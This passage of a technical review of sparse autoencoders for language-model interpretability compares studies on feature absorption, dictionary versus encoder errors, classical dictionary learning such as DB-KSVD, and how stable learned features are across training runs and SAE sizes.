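Tang and colleagues' account of absorption is less convincing. They prove that if one latent can respond to several breeds of dog, an encoder can also give one breed its own latent and leave the rest together. This shows that absorption is possible, but not why training would favour it. Their loss has no L1 term, and because it treats features one at a time, it leaves out the inputs on which parent and child features are active together. This simplification is also accurate only when features are extremely sparse. Their error bound grows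 with the square of the average number of active features, and at an average of one it equals the largest possible reconstruction error.

In their framework, when there are more latents than features, many dictionaries can also reach zero simplified loss, including some that contain none of the true features. The proposed remedy, feature anchoring, ties some latents to directions the researcher already knows. On 1,000 synthetic features in 768 dimensions, it raised a TopK SAE's recovery of the other features from 84.9% to 87.6%. However, the test compared the true directions with encoder weights instead of atoms, and an accurate encoder's weights need not point along the atoms.

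### Conditions on any optimal dictionary

Dorrell asks what conditions any dictionary must satisfy if no small change can lower its loss, leaving aside what the true features are. The analysis covers non-negative codes with an L1 penalty and an encoder that always finds the best code.

The main condition relates the angle between two atoms to when their latents are active. For two latents p and c, consider only the activations where p is off. Divide c's coefficient on each by its average over the whole dataset, and subtract 1. The result is −1 wherever c is also off, and larger where c is on. For the dictionary to be optimal, minus the cosine between the two atoms must lie between the smallest and largest of these values. (The full condition applies to all latents at once and replaces this interval with a convex hull, the smallest convex set containing the data points.)

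A child c is off whenever its parent p is off, so the only value is −1. The cosine must then be 1, which would make the two atoms identical. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain a distinct parent and child, whatever the angle between them.

Splitting and absorption both resolve the conflict by making the latents mutually exclusive. Splitting gives each breed its own latent. Absorption does this for only some breeds and leaves the old parent latent to cover "any other dog". In the merged dictionary, the golden retriever latent is sometimes on when the "dog" latent is off, so the interval is wider and includes the required value of −0.71.

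A second condition applies to features missing from the dictionary. Such a feature can remain in the reconstruction error if it varies enough while each latent is off. If "labrador" has no latent and appears only when "dog" is active, the "dog" atom must include some of the "labrador" direction, even if the two features' directions are at right angles. This is the hedging that Chanin and colleagues found, and the condition implies it without assuming a true dictionary.

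The theory also predicts that when a quantity varies along one line and the penalty is very small, one latent is enough if the quantity is at its minimum more than half the time. Otherwise, the best solution uses two latents with opposite atoms. This fits earlier observations of Gemma 2 SAEs, in which latents that fired on 10 to 50% of inputs formed opposite pairs. The pairs disappeared when the codes could be negative.

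Dorrell tested the main condition on an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. Among 3,700 frequently active latents, no pair violated the condition on the kind of text used for training. Violations appeared when the SAE processed French or German Wikipedia, computer code, or activations from other layers. On French text, for example, a latent for French loan words was active whenever a grammatical latent for "as" or "like" was.

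Passing the test shows that a dictionary suits its training data, but its atoms may still differ from the model's real features. Suppose a model represents "dog" and "golden retriever" as separate directions, and "dog" is active whenever "golden retriever" is. A dictionary that contains both directions then fails the test. The test's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for an optimum, and they don't directly apply to TopK or JumpReLU SAEs.

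### Merged atoms as short descriptions

Whether a merged atom is an error depends on what the dictionary is for. It is an error if the aim is to recover the factors that generated the activations. Searching for dogs with the "dog" latent would miss every golden retriever, and switching that latent off would leave the "dog" direction in the activations for golden retrievers.

If the aim is to describe the activations briefly, the merged atom may be correct. A "golden retriever" latent that includes "dog" loses no information as long as every golden retriever is a dog, so a separate "dog" latent does not need to fire with it.

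The L1 penalty and the limit on k reward short descriptions of activations, but a short description may not separate the factors a model uses, as SAE latents would have to do to be the model's variables. In the Gemma experiment, one latent was enough to describe the activation for "short", but the model relied on the "starts with S" direction within that latent to name the word's first letter.

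## Telling a bad dictionary from bad inference

When an SAE assigns the wrong features to an activation, the error could come from its dictionary or its encoder. Researchers can distinguish the two using synthetic data, because they know the true dictionary and can replace one part of the SAE at a time.

### Changing one part at a time

| Dictionary | Codes from | What a low score would mean |
|---|---|---|
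| True | a search | the problem is too hard for the search, even with the right atoms |
| Learned by a classical algorithm | a search | dictionary learning is hard on this data |
| The SAE's | a search | the SAE's atoms are wrong |
| The SAE's | the SAE's encoder | the atoms, the encoder or both are at fault |

Comparing a search with the SAE's own encoder on the SAE's dictionary isolates the effect of inference, while running the same search on different dictionaries isolates the effect of the atoms. Running the search on the true dictionary gives an upper bound on its performance.

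Barin-Pacela and colleagues made all these comparisons in a study first released in March 2026. For the search, they used FISTA, which solves the same L1 problem as ISTA but converges faster. Before each update, FISTA moves the code further in the direction of its last change. After t updates, the upper bound on the objective's distance from its minimum is proportional to 1/t², compared with 1/t for ISTA. FISTA's solution has the same bias as ISTA's. To learn a dictionary, they alternated FISTA with updates to the atoms, a method they call DL-FISTA.

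Their main score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which takes three steps to compute.

1. Correlate each latent with each true feature across the test activations.
2. Pair every latent with a different feature so that the total correlation is as high as possible.
3. Average the correlations of the pairs.

An MCC of 1 means that each latent follows its own feature exactly, apart from order and scale. A low MCC can result from a bad dictionary, bad inference or both, so the paper adds two narrower measures. The first, the cosine between matched atoms, depends only on the dictionary. The second, support precision, is the share of active latents whose features are actually present.

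### Withheld combinations

The study also tests whether a method still works when familiar features appear in new combinations. Feature 1 appeared only with features from the first half of the list in the training data, and only with features from the second half in the test data. The training data also included second-half features, but never with feature 1. Active features had strengths between 0 and 1, and a classifier had to predict from the codes whether feature 1's strength exceeded 0.5.

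A small change to the three-vector example shows how an encoder can fail this test. Suppose the training data pairs feature 2 with feature 1 or feature 3, but never pairs 1 with 3. The reading

max(0, x₁ + x₂/√3)

then gives the exact strength of feature 1 on every training activation. On the withheld code (3, 0, 1), whose activation is (2.5, −0.866), it gives 2 instead of 3, because it subtracts the third feature's strength from the first's. If all strengths are uniform between 0 and 1, a threshold of 0.5 on this reading classifies every training activation correctly but only 62.5% of the withheld ones. All the errors are misses. Barin-Pacela and colleagues derive the accuracy for other angles in the plane and also find only misses, an awkward result for anyone using such a classifier to detect something dangerous.

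A search restricted to non-negative codes returns (3, 0, 1), because it uses only the dictionary and the activation. Giving the encoder more capacity is not enough. In a similar test with three features, an SAE with an extra encoder layer of 256 units recovered the combinations in its training data almost perfectly, but it still encoded activations from the withheld combination as if they came from those training combinations.

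### The case against the dictionary

The larger experiments had between 50 and 10,000 features (m), with 10 active at a time (k), and 5,000 training activations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues set the number of dimensions close to 2k ln(m/k), the minimum that a search needs.

| Dictionary | Codes from | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| True | FISTA | at least 0.95 on familiar combinations and 0.83 on withheld ones, at every size |
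| Learned with DL-FISTA | FISTA | about 0.75 to 0.95 where learning succeeded; about 0.3 at 10,000 features |
| The SAE's | FISTA | about 0.15 to 0.4, with one exception |
| The SAE's | the SAE's encoder | about 0.15 to 0.4 |

The true dictionary's scores show that the problem was solvable at every size. Replacing an SAE's encoder with FISTA barely helped, but replacing its dictionary with one from DL-FISTA helped a lot up to about 1,000 features. Barin-Pacela and colleagues therefore conclude that the dictionary is the bottleneck. Its atoms pointed in the wrong directions. Their lengths were right, and restoring the true lengths made no difference.

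The SAEs still performed poorly when given more training data. With 100 features in 47 dimensions, DL-FISTA's MCC rose from about 0.5 with 100 training activations to 0.98 with 1,000. ReLU and TopK SAEs levelled off at around 0.35 to 0.45, even with 100,000 activations. The JumpReLU SAE's MCC fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1 as the training data increased.

The classifier's results on withheld combinations were similar. With up to 500 features, it was 92% accurate on DL-FISTA's codes, compared with 83% for a linear probe on the raw activations. SAE codes had no consistent advantage over the raw activations at any size.

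SAE dictionaries were still useful as a starting point for DL-FISTA. With 100 features, starting from a TopK SAE's dictionary raised the MCC on withheld combinations from 0.87 to 0.94 in five rounds of updates. A random dictionary started at 0.30 and took about 50 rounds to reach the same level. At 5,000 features and above, the SAE dictionary's advantage disappeared.

### Weak points in the case

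The starting score of 0.87 is the exception in the table. It comes from the test with 100 features, where the TopK SAE learned a good dictionary but its encoder limited its performance. The dictionary's atoms had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true ones. FISTA scored 0.87 with that dictionary on withheld combinations, while the SAE's own encoder scored no more than about 0.45 even on familiar ones.

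The poor ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries may be due more to the weak sparsity penalty than to SAEs in general. The penalty weight was 0.0001, a thousandth of the weight used for FISTA, and the SAEs were hardly sparse, with about 90% of their latents active in one set of results. A ReLU SAE with at least 2d latents can reconstruct every input without learning any true atom. These SAEs had 100 latents for 47 dimensions, and so weak a penalty did little to favor the true dictionary over such a solution.

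At the largest sizes, the shortage of data becomes severe. Among 5,000 features, each appears in only about 10 of the 5,000 training activations. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *DB-KSVD*, cite a lower bound for noisy data under which the number of samples needed grows as m², so 5,000 features would need 2,500 times as many samples as 100. The atoms from both SAEs and DL-FISTA had cosines of about 0.2 to 0.35 with the true ones at this size. By a rough calculation, the closest of 5,000 random directions in 125 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.32 with any given atom. These dictionaries had apparently learned next to nothing, so they offer little guidance about SAEs trained on billions of activations. (The study is inconsistent about TopK at this size. Its text puts TopK among the failures, but a figure caption gives its cosine as above 0.9 at all sizes.)

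In the August 2026 conference version of their paper, Barin-Pacela and colleagues attributed the failures to amortisation and reported that a search substantially improved results on withheld combinations, even with an SAE's dictionary. In a revision that October, they blamed the dictionary instead. An appendix to the revision still describes consistent gains from replacing the encoder. For example, with a better-chosen penalty, FISTA raised the MCC from about 0.25 to 0.4 for some SAEs at 5,000 features, though this is far below the 0.95 possible with the true dictionary.

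Their tests on language models do not settle the matter. For Pythia-70M, they trained dictionaries of 2,048 atoms on only 50,000 tokens and tested them on eight text classification datasets. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 latents, the three accuracies compared were 95.79, 94.63 and 95.62%, a spread of little more than one point. Even a larger spread would be hard to interpret, because a method can predict one label accurately while recovering almost none of the features. In the synthetic experiment with 10,000 features, the linear probe's MCC was 0.07, yet it ranked activations where feature 1 was strong above activations without it about 93% of the time.

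### The case against the encoder

A synthetic experiment by Nelson and colleagues, released in May 2026, suggests the opposite. They generated 768-dimensional activations from 4,096 random atoms, with 40 active at a time, and trained several SAEs of each type from different random starts. They scored agreement between two training runs by matching the two dictionaries, then dividing the number of features active in both codes by the number active in either.

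| SAE | Cosine between dictionaries | Overlap, own encoder | Overlap, orthogonal matching pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.172 |
| AbsTopK | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.914 |
| AbsTopK with a five-step encoder | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.997 |

An overlap of 0.487 means two runs agree on about 26 of the 40 active features, and 0.914 means about 38. For AbsTopK, changing only the inference method therefore removed most of the disagreement. The dictionaries were already good enough for two runs to agree, and the low overlap came mainly from the one-pass encoder.

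The five-step encoder works like LISTA, with AbsTopK in place of soft thresholding. Because it was trained together with its dictionary, it also improved the atoms. Running orthogonal matching pursuit with each dictionary separates this effect from the effect on the codes. The overlap it achieved rose from 0.914 with the AbsTopK dictionary to 0.997 with the five-step one, a much smaller gain than from replacing the encoder. The five-step SAE also had a penalty to keep atoms that are active together distinct, but the penalty made almost no difference without the extra steps.

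The other failure in this experiment came from the encoder, but TopK's came from its dictionary. About half the true coefficients were negative, and TopK's non-negative codes could represent them only with additional atoms. The two runs learned different dictionaries, and a better search barely helped.

When the true atoms were clustered instead of spread evenly, both the dictionary and the inference mattered. The AbsTopK encoder's overlap was 0.393, using orthogonal matching pursuit instead raised it to 0.675, and the five-step SAE reached 0.873 with its own encoder. Related features in real networks also have overlapping atoms, so the clustered case may be more relevant.

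Two runs that agree could both be wrong in the same way, but this is unlikely for the five-step SAE on the evenly spread atoms, whose mean squared error was only 0.001. The uniqueness theorems suggest that a dictionary of the right size that reconstructs noiseless sparse data almost perfectly is close to the true one. The other SAEs had mean squared errors above 0.3, so agreement between their runs is weaker evidence that they found the true dictionary.

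### Why the two studies might disagree

One possible explanation is the number of spare dimensions. The rule of thumb from the phase-transition experiments gives:

- For 100 features with 10 active, 2 × 10 × ln(100/10) is about 46. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used 47 dimensions.
- For 4,096 features with 40 active, 2 × 40 × ln(4,096/40) is about 370. Nelson and colleagues used 768.

A small error in the atoms could make a search fail when there are barely more dimensions than required. With twice the required number, a search could succeed even with an imperfect dictionary, and the weakness of a one-pass encoder would be easier to see.

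This cannot be the whole explanation. DL-FISTA learned a nearly perfect dictionary in the same 47 dimensions, and FISTA did well there with the TopK SAE's atoms. SAEs also still scored poorly when Barin-Pacela and colleagues gave them more dimensions. However, that result used the SAEs' own encoders, so the fault could lie in either the encoder or the dictionary. Running FISTA on SAE dictionaries with twice the required dimensions would test this directly.

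The studies also differ in several other ways.

| | Barin-Pacela and colleagues | Nelson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training activations | 5,000 in the tests with fixed SAE dictionaries | about 82 million |
| Average appearances per feature | 500 with 100 features; 5 with 10,000 | 800,000 |
| True coefficients | between 0 and 1, many of them weak | positive or negative, all of them strong |
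| SAEs | ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and MP-SAE | TopK and AbsTopK variants |
| Test data | familiar and withheld combinations | the same distribution as in training |
| Score | correlation with the true features | agreement between runs |

Coefficient strength could matter as much as the amount of data. Nelson and colleagues drew 4,096 values from a normal distribution and kept the 40 largest in absolute value, so the weakest active feature was typically more than half as strong as the strongest. If strengths are instead drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, a tenth of the active features fall below 0.1, and a search can easily miss them or confuse them with interference.

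Sparsity offers a simpler way to reconcile much of the evidence. The SAEs with good dictionaries were TopK on non-negative data and AbsTopK on signed data. Both strictly limited the number of active features, k, and allowed the signs that the data required. For both, searching for the codes worked much better than using the encoder. The dictionary failed first when the sparsity penalty was too weak, the codes had the wrong signs, or data was scarce. So neither the dictionary nor the encoder is the bottleneck for SAEs in general.

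### Evidence from language models

With a real model, researchers can still change the inference method, but they have no true dictionary to provide an upper bound. Sun et al. (2026), in *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared amortised codes with codes refined or computed separately for each activation. According to Vafaii and colleagues' summary of the results on Pythia-160M, the codes fitted to each activation affected a chosen concept more selectively and generally scored higher when used to change the model's output. Better inference can therefore make SAE features more useful.

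The gap between an SAE's encoder and a better inference algorithm may be small for some dictionaries. Mendoza-Smith took an SAE whose atoms each have seven nonzero coordinates and compared its encoder with a version of orthogonal matching pursuit. Their choices of active features overlapped by about 82%, and refitting the coefficients reduced the relative reconstruction error by only 0.024. But this version chose all its atoms in one step, using much the same calculation as the encoder, so a full search might have overlapped less with the encoder.

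### DB-KSVD

Another approach replaces both the encoder and the decoder of the SAE with classical methods. K-SVD had long been too slow for this, but Valentin and colleagues made it fast enough with three main changes.

- The algorithm computes all inner products between atoms in advance. After matching pursuit subtracts an atom, it can update every score from this table instead of comparing the new residual with the whole dictionary.
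- Many processors update different atoms at the same time, instead of one after another.
- Each round uses a batch of 65,536 activations instead of the whole dataset.

Learning 4,096 atoms from 2.6 million Gemma-2-2B activations at k = 20 took about 8 minutes, compared with an estimated time of more than 30 days for a standard implementation.

The comparison between DB-KSVD and existing SAEs used six tests from SAEBench, a standard set of SAE benchmarks, and dictionaries of 4,096 and 16,384 atoms. With 4,096 atoms on Gemma-2-2B, DB-KSVD did better than ReLU SAEs on everything except automated descriptions of the latents and one sparse probing comparison. It performed about as well as newer SAEs such as Matryoshka BatchTopK, again except on automated descriptions. Results on Pythia-160M were similar. On the image model DINOv2-B at k = 32, DB-KSVD explained slightly more variance than an SAE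 (0.817 against 0.794) but was less accurate on sparse probing (0.893 against 0.932).

Valentin and colleagues suggest that two such different algorithms may get similar scores because both are close to the theoretical limit. If so, the SAE dictionaries for Gemma are much better than those in the synthetic experiments, where classical dictionary learning was far ahead of SAEs. The Gemma SAEs were trained on much more data, which could explain the difference.

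DB-KSVD and TopK SAEs could also score nearly the same because they fail in the same way. Both are optimized to reconstruct activations with a limited number of atoms, and this objective favors merging a parent feature into its child. Both could therefore approach the best possible value of the objective and still miss the true features.

The benchmarks may also be insensitive to errors in the dictionary. DB-KSVD learned many pairs of almost identical atoms, especially at low k, but its scores were still competitive. Adding a Matryoshka structure made the atoms more distinct and improved the scores for automated descriptions and absorption, but slightly worsened those for removing spurious correlations and preserving the model's predictions. If a dictionary with many near-duplicates can match an SAE on most of these tests, similar scores are weak evidence that either method has found the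 model's features.

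## Whether repeated training runs agree

Nobody knows a language model's true dictionary, but researchers can train the same SAE twice from different random starting weights and compare the results. The dictionary is stable if both runs learn nearly the same atoms, in any order. The codes are stable if, once the atoms are matched, both runs activate the same latents with similar strengths on the same inputs.

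### What agreement can show

Agreement between runs does not show that the dictionary they learned is correct. If both runs merge "dog" into the "golden retriever" atom, their atoms and codes agree perfectly, but both are wrong. A method that ignored the data and always returned the same dictionary would also be perfectly stable.

Disagreement between runs is more informative than agreement. If only one dictionary is correct, two runs that return different dictionaries cannot both have found it. But the individual atoms may still be right. If the model has more features than the SAE has latents, each run might learn a different subset of the features. Disagreement therefore refutes the claim that one SAE lists *the* features of a model, but it doesn't show that any particular latent is spurious.

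### How often features recur

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each on a feedforward layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They paired the latents using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity, once for the atoms and once for the encoder weights. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

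Paulo and Belrose found that separate training runs shared only 42% of their SAE latents. The figure was 30% for an SAE with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B. When they compared nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's latents appeared in no other run. Some of these latents had good descriptions, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The latent matched to it in another run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the activations, not a universal list of features.

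In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often individual features recur across training runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2, and counted a feature as recurring in another run if that run contained an atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the feature's own. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs, but few features were close to that figure. About 52% recurred in at least 95% of runs, and 10% recurred in at most 5%.

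The unstable features fired less than half as often as the stable ones, and their descriptions more often mentioned surface patterns such as word fragments. Removing them also did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable features, even though four times as many were removed to allow for their lower frequency. Longer training reduced the share of unstable features, but about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

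A control experiment suggests that the stable features reflect something GPT-2 learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although automated descriptions of the latents could still score well.

### Matching rules and thresholds

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that consistency is more attainable than such results suggest. They match atoms one-to-one between two runs and average the absolute cosine similarities of the matched pairs. TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents, trained on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, scored about 0.80 on this measure.

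The 0.80 and the 42% conflict less than they seem to, because 0.80 is an average and 42% is the share above a threshold. By a rough calculation, an atom's best match among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.14, so the average would be 0.80 if 77% of the atoms matched perfectly and the rest matched only by chance. Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder weights to agree and used a wider SAE on a different part of the model, while Song and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency.

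Unrelated directions in 768 dimensions almost never reach the usual cosine threshold of 0.7 by chance, but two atoms that just reach it are about 46 degrees apart. The true "golden retriever" atom (0, 1) and the merged atom (0.71, 0.71) have a cosine of 0.71, so a run that learned the true atom and a run that absorbed "dog" into it would count as agreeing. Gerasimov and colleagues found that a higher threshold lowered the stable share for every type of SAE they tested but didn't change the ranking of the types.

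Requiring one-to-one matching made little difference in either seed study, but it matters more when an SAE has more latents than there are true features. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on synthetic data with 80 true features. The best-matching latents had an average cosine of 0.95 with the true features, but two runs scored only 0.77 against each other. The first score depends only on the best match for each true feature, while the second includes all 160 latents. Two runs can therefore disagree even though each contains a nearly correct dictionary.

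The studies also disagree about which SAEs are most stable. Song and colleagues found TopK and BatchTopK SAEs most stable and ReLU less so, partly because many latents in their ReLU SAE rarely fired and matched poorly. The other two studies found ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty more stable than TopK. The table gives some of Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 results.

| SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Features in at least 95% of runs | Features in at most 5% |
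|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60% | 3.8% |

The most stable SAE had the worst reconstruction, and raising k made TopK less stable. Song and colleagues suggest using agreement between runs to choose k, which worked in their synthetic tests. On GPT-2, that would mean choosing the smallest k in the table. If the true k is higher, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated for Gemma-2-2B, this method could lead to choosing SAEs with similar features across runs because they share the same distortion.

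Song and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for TopK's consistency. They prove that if the encoder exactly recovers every k-sparse code from the activation the decoder makes of it, the dictionary's spark must exceed 2k, as the uniqueness theorems require. The proof is valid, but the rank argument behind the amortisation gap theorem shows that a one-pass encoder cannot achieve this exact recovery in superposition when k is at least 2, so the support for TopK's consistency comes from the experiments.

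### Different axes for the same subspace

Unstable atoms might be different descriptions of the same part of activation space, like the rotated dictionaries in the three-vector example. Two runs could then find the same plane but have no atoms in common.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested a larger version with 100 synthetic features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 features in nearly every run, but atoms for the 20 in the plane recurred only about 25% of the time. On GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one run's unstable atoms also described other runs' unstable atoms well.

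The evidence from GPT-2 is less specific than the evidence from the synthetic case. The unstable atoms had an effective dimension of 59 to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. That is still more than 450 dimensions, far more than a few planes would occupy. Some of the difference between the two sets would arise anyway because the unstable set is only a fifth as large. Gerasimov and colleagues say that shared subspaces may not explain every unstable feature.

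They also found a way to improve stability after training. They pooled the atoms from several runs, removed near-duplicates and initialized a new SAE with the ones that recurred most often. After brief further training, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE.

### Archetypal SAEs

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) obtains stability across training runs by requiring each atom to be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. Storing a weight for every activation would take too much memory, so each atom is instead a weighted average of 32,000 cluster centres. A relaxed version adds a small correction to each atom.

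On the image model DINOv2, with 2,000 atoms, the relaxed version raised the average cosine between runs from 0.54 to 0.93. It explained 89.3% of the variance, almost the same as TopK's 89.5%.

The constraint makes the atoms overlap more. The coherence rose from 0.73 to 0.97, so at least two atoms were only about 13 degrees apart. The stable rank, which is low when a few directions dominate a dictionary, fell from 142 to 6. A single direction therefore accounted for about 17% of the atoms' total squared length, compared with 0.7% for TopK. Fel and colleagues count the low rank as an advantage because it indicates structure among the concepts, but overlapping atoms make it harder for sparse inference to determine which ones are active. Their stability score covers only the dictionary, so it would not reveal this problem.

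Some of the agreement may also come from a shared starting point. The published pseudocode initialises each atom at one of the cluster centres, in a fixed order, so runs that use the same centres begin with the same dictionary.

The constraint can also exclude the true atoms. If "golden retriever" occurs only with "dog", the raw activations are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and no weighted average of them points along (0, 1), the "golden retriever" direction. Subtracting the mean activation first, as standardising the data normally does, removes this particular problem. A large enough correction might also remove it.

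Some evidence suggests that the archetypal atoms are more accurate as well as more stable. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects and tested whether a single latent could detect each object. Across four vision models, the relaxed archetypal version averaged 94 to 96% accuracy, while TopK averaged 81 to 83%. With 9 to 20 possible objects, always answering "absent" would be right 56 to 80% of the time, so TopK's latents may have detected little.

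### Stable dictionaries with unstable codes

Two runs can learn the same dictionary but produce different codes. As in the example of four atoms in one plane, their encoders can reconstruct equally well while activating different features. Nelson and colleagues therefore define an SAE as identifiable only if independent runs give both nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same codes.

Their approximate RIP rules out such ambiguity. It requires that, for two activations drawn at random, the dictionary nearly preserves the length of every code that uses only atoms active on at least one of them. Their convergence theorem relies on this condition and also requires the reconstruction error to be small on almost every activation, not just on average.

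While formalising the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language, Nelson and colleagues found that one assumption about the variety of the data was too weak. Activations that share a support in one SAE may have several different supports in the other, and the codes have to remain varied within each group of activations that shares a support in both. A stronger assumption about how the coefficients are distributed fixed the proof.

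Unlike the full RIP, the approximate version can be turned into a practical measurement. Nelson and colleagues take the 2k latents with the largest readings on an activation, add up the squared inner products between their atoms and divide by 2k. With k = 40 and 768 dimensions, random atoms would score about 0.10. A TopK SAE on Pythia-160M scored 0.183, and a training penalty on this quantity lowered the score of an AbsTopK SAE to 0.114, close to the random level. But the score is an average, so it can miss violations of the theorem's worst-case condition. Two identical atoms among the 80 would violate that condition completely but add only 0.025 to the score.

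The table shows their results on real activations, with 4,096 atoms and k = 40. They measure overlap between the active features of two runs the same way as in their synthetic experiment.

| Model and SAE | Squared error | Cosine between dictionaries | Overlap, own encoder | Overlap, orthogonal matching pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.350 |
| Pythia-160M, AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.398 |
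| Pythia-160M, AbsTopK with penalty | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.472 |
| Pythia-160M, penalty and five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.343 |
| DINOv2, TopK | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 | 0.320 |
| DINOv2, AbsTopK | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 | 0.374 |
| DINOv2, AbsTopK with penalty | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 | 0.386 |
| DINOv2, penalty and five-step encoder | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 | 0.305 |

The two TopK dictionaries for Pythia had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, but their codes agreed on only about 23 of 40 active features. AbsTopK raised the number to about 31, but made almost no difference on DINOv2.

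The five-step encoder made runs agree almost perfectly on synthetic data. On both real models, it gave the best reconstruction but the least agreement between runs, which shared about 22 of 40 features on Pythia. Nelson and colleagues suspect that different runs get stuck at different solutions. A more flexible encoder may also let more dictionaries work equally well. Nelson and colleagues' theorem can't show which explanation is right, because it guarantees close agreement only as the error approaches zero, and an error of 0.148 is still large for activations of length 1.

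Orthogonal matching pursuit produced less agreement between runs than the SAEs' own encoders in every row, whereas the synthetic result for AbsTopK was the opposite. Greater agreement did not visibly improve sparse probing, where all four Pythia SAEs scored between 0.906 and 0.909.

### The atomic theory

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proposes an explanation for why SAEs vary so much even if real models have a single true dictionary. It assumes that every activation is exactly Dz, where D is a dictionary of M atoms and z is non-negative with at most K active features. It also assumes that D does not shrink the difference between two K-sparse codes too much, and that every combination of K features occurs with sufficiently varied strengths.

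Their first theorem compares the true dictionary with any other that also fits exactly and meets the same condition on shrinkage.

- No other dictionary can use fewer than K active features, however many atoms it has.
- A dictionary with fewer than M atoms must use at least 2K active features on some activation.
- A dictionary with M atoms and at most K active features is the true one, apart from order.

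The proof of the second claim links each true atom to the learned atoms needed to build it. If the learned codes always used fewer than 2K atoms, these links would allow each true atom to be paired with a different learned atom, so there would have to be at least M learned atoms. The first claim is consistent with the "red triangle" latent, which replaced two active features with one, because that latent works only if the strengths of "red" and "triangle" keep a fixed ratio, and the theorem assumes that they vary.

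Real SAEs are probably too small and never fit exactly. The second theorem, the recovery principle, covers this case. It assumes that no feature always accompanies another, and that an SAE with m latents, fewer than M, uses the correct K and reaches an error within a constant factor of the best possible. Such an SAE approximately recovers every atom whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all atoms beyond the m most common.

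On this account, SAEs of different sizes differ because they all find features from the same list, starting with the most common, but get different distances down it. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom falls as 1/i², the number of atoms an SAE with m latents is guaranteed to find grows only as √m. Ignoring the constant, that is 64 atoms for an SAE with 4,096 latents.

Another version of the theorem allows families with one parent and two children. It shows that a large enough SAE has latents that fire on nearly the same inputs as the parent and each child, although the children's directions remain ambiguous. Absorption cannot remove the parent latent because the theorem assumes that a child is sometimes much stronger than its parent. Subtracting the child's share would then make the parent's coefficient negative.

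### Testing the theory on embedding models

Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on Google's gemini-embedding-2 and NVIDIA's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which each turn a text into a single vector. They counted two atoms as matching if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

Their first prediction was that features of small SAEs would also appear in all larger ones. About 70% of the atoms in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a match in each of the five larger sizes. The table compares this persistence with agreement between two runs of the same size on the Gemini model.

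| Latents | Matched in a second run of the same size | Matched in every larger SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 (92%) | 303 (59%) |
| 4,096 | 3,564 (87%) | 2,974 (73%) |
| 32,768 | 17,856 (54%) | 15,881 (48%) |

An SAE with 32,768 latents matched larger SAEs nearly as often as it matched a second run of its own size. Most of the mismatch at that width could therefore come from random initialization rather than the change in size.

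The second prediction was that SAEs trained on different datasets should share the features common to both datasets. With 16,384 latents and five datasets, pairs of SAEs shared 26 to 59% of their atoms. As a baseline, principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance, shared at most 15% of its directions between datasets, and usually close to none. PCA is a weak baseline because its directions can rotate freely when their variances are similar. Some of the datasets also overlapped, which makes agreement easier.

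The third prediction was that parent features lost to splitting would return in larger SAEs. The tests used hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species. At every level of each hierarchy, the best single latents were most accurate in SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. In the Gemini SAEs, the best latent for "starts with a" fired on 96% of test words starting with "ab" when the SAE had 512 latents, 24% when it had 2,048 and 95% when it had 131,072.

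But k also rose with width, from 32 to 128. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs the higher k, the dip disappeared, so the parent may have vanished because k was too low rather than because the dictionary was too small. This would help explain why Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found more absorption in wider SAEs, since training a wider SAE with too few active latents still favors merging.

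### Common features, rare features and hidden layers

The two accounts fit much of the same evidence. Paulo and Belrose observe that SAEs seem to diverge as they grow, and the share of matched atoms in the Gemini table does fall from 92% to 54%. But the number of matched atoms rises from 470 to 17,856, as the atomic theory predicts. The set of reproducible features can grow while the set of features that depend on the random start grows even faster.

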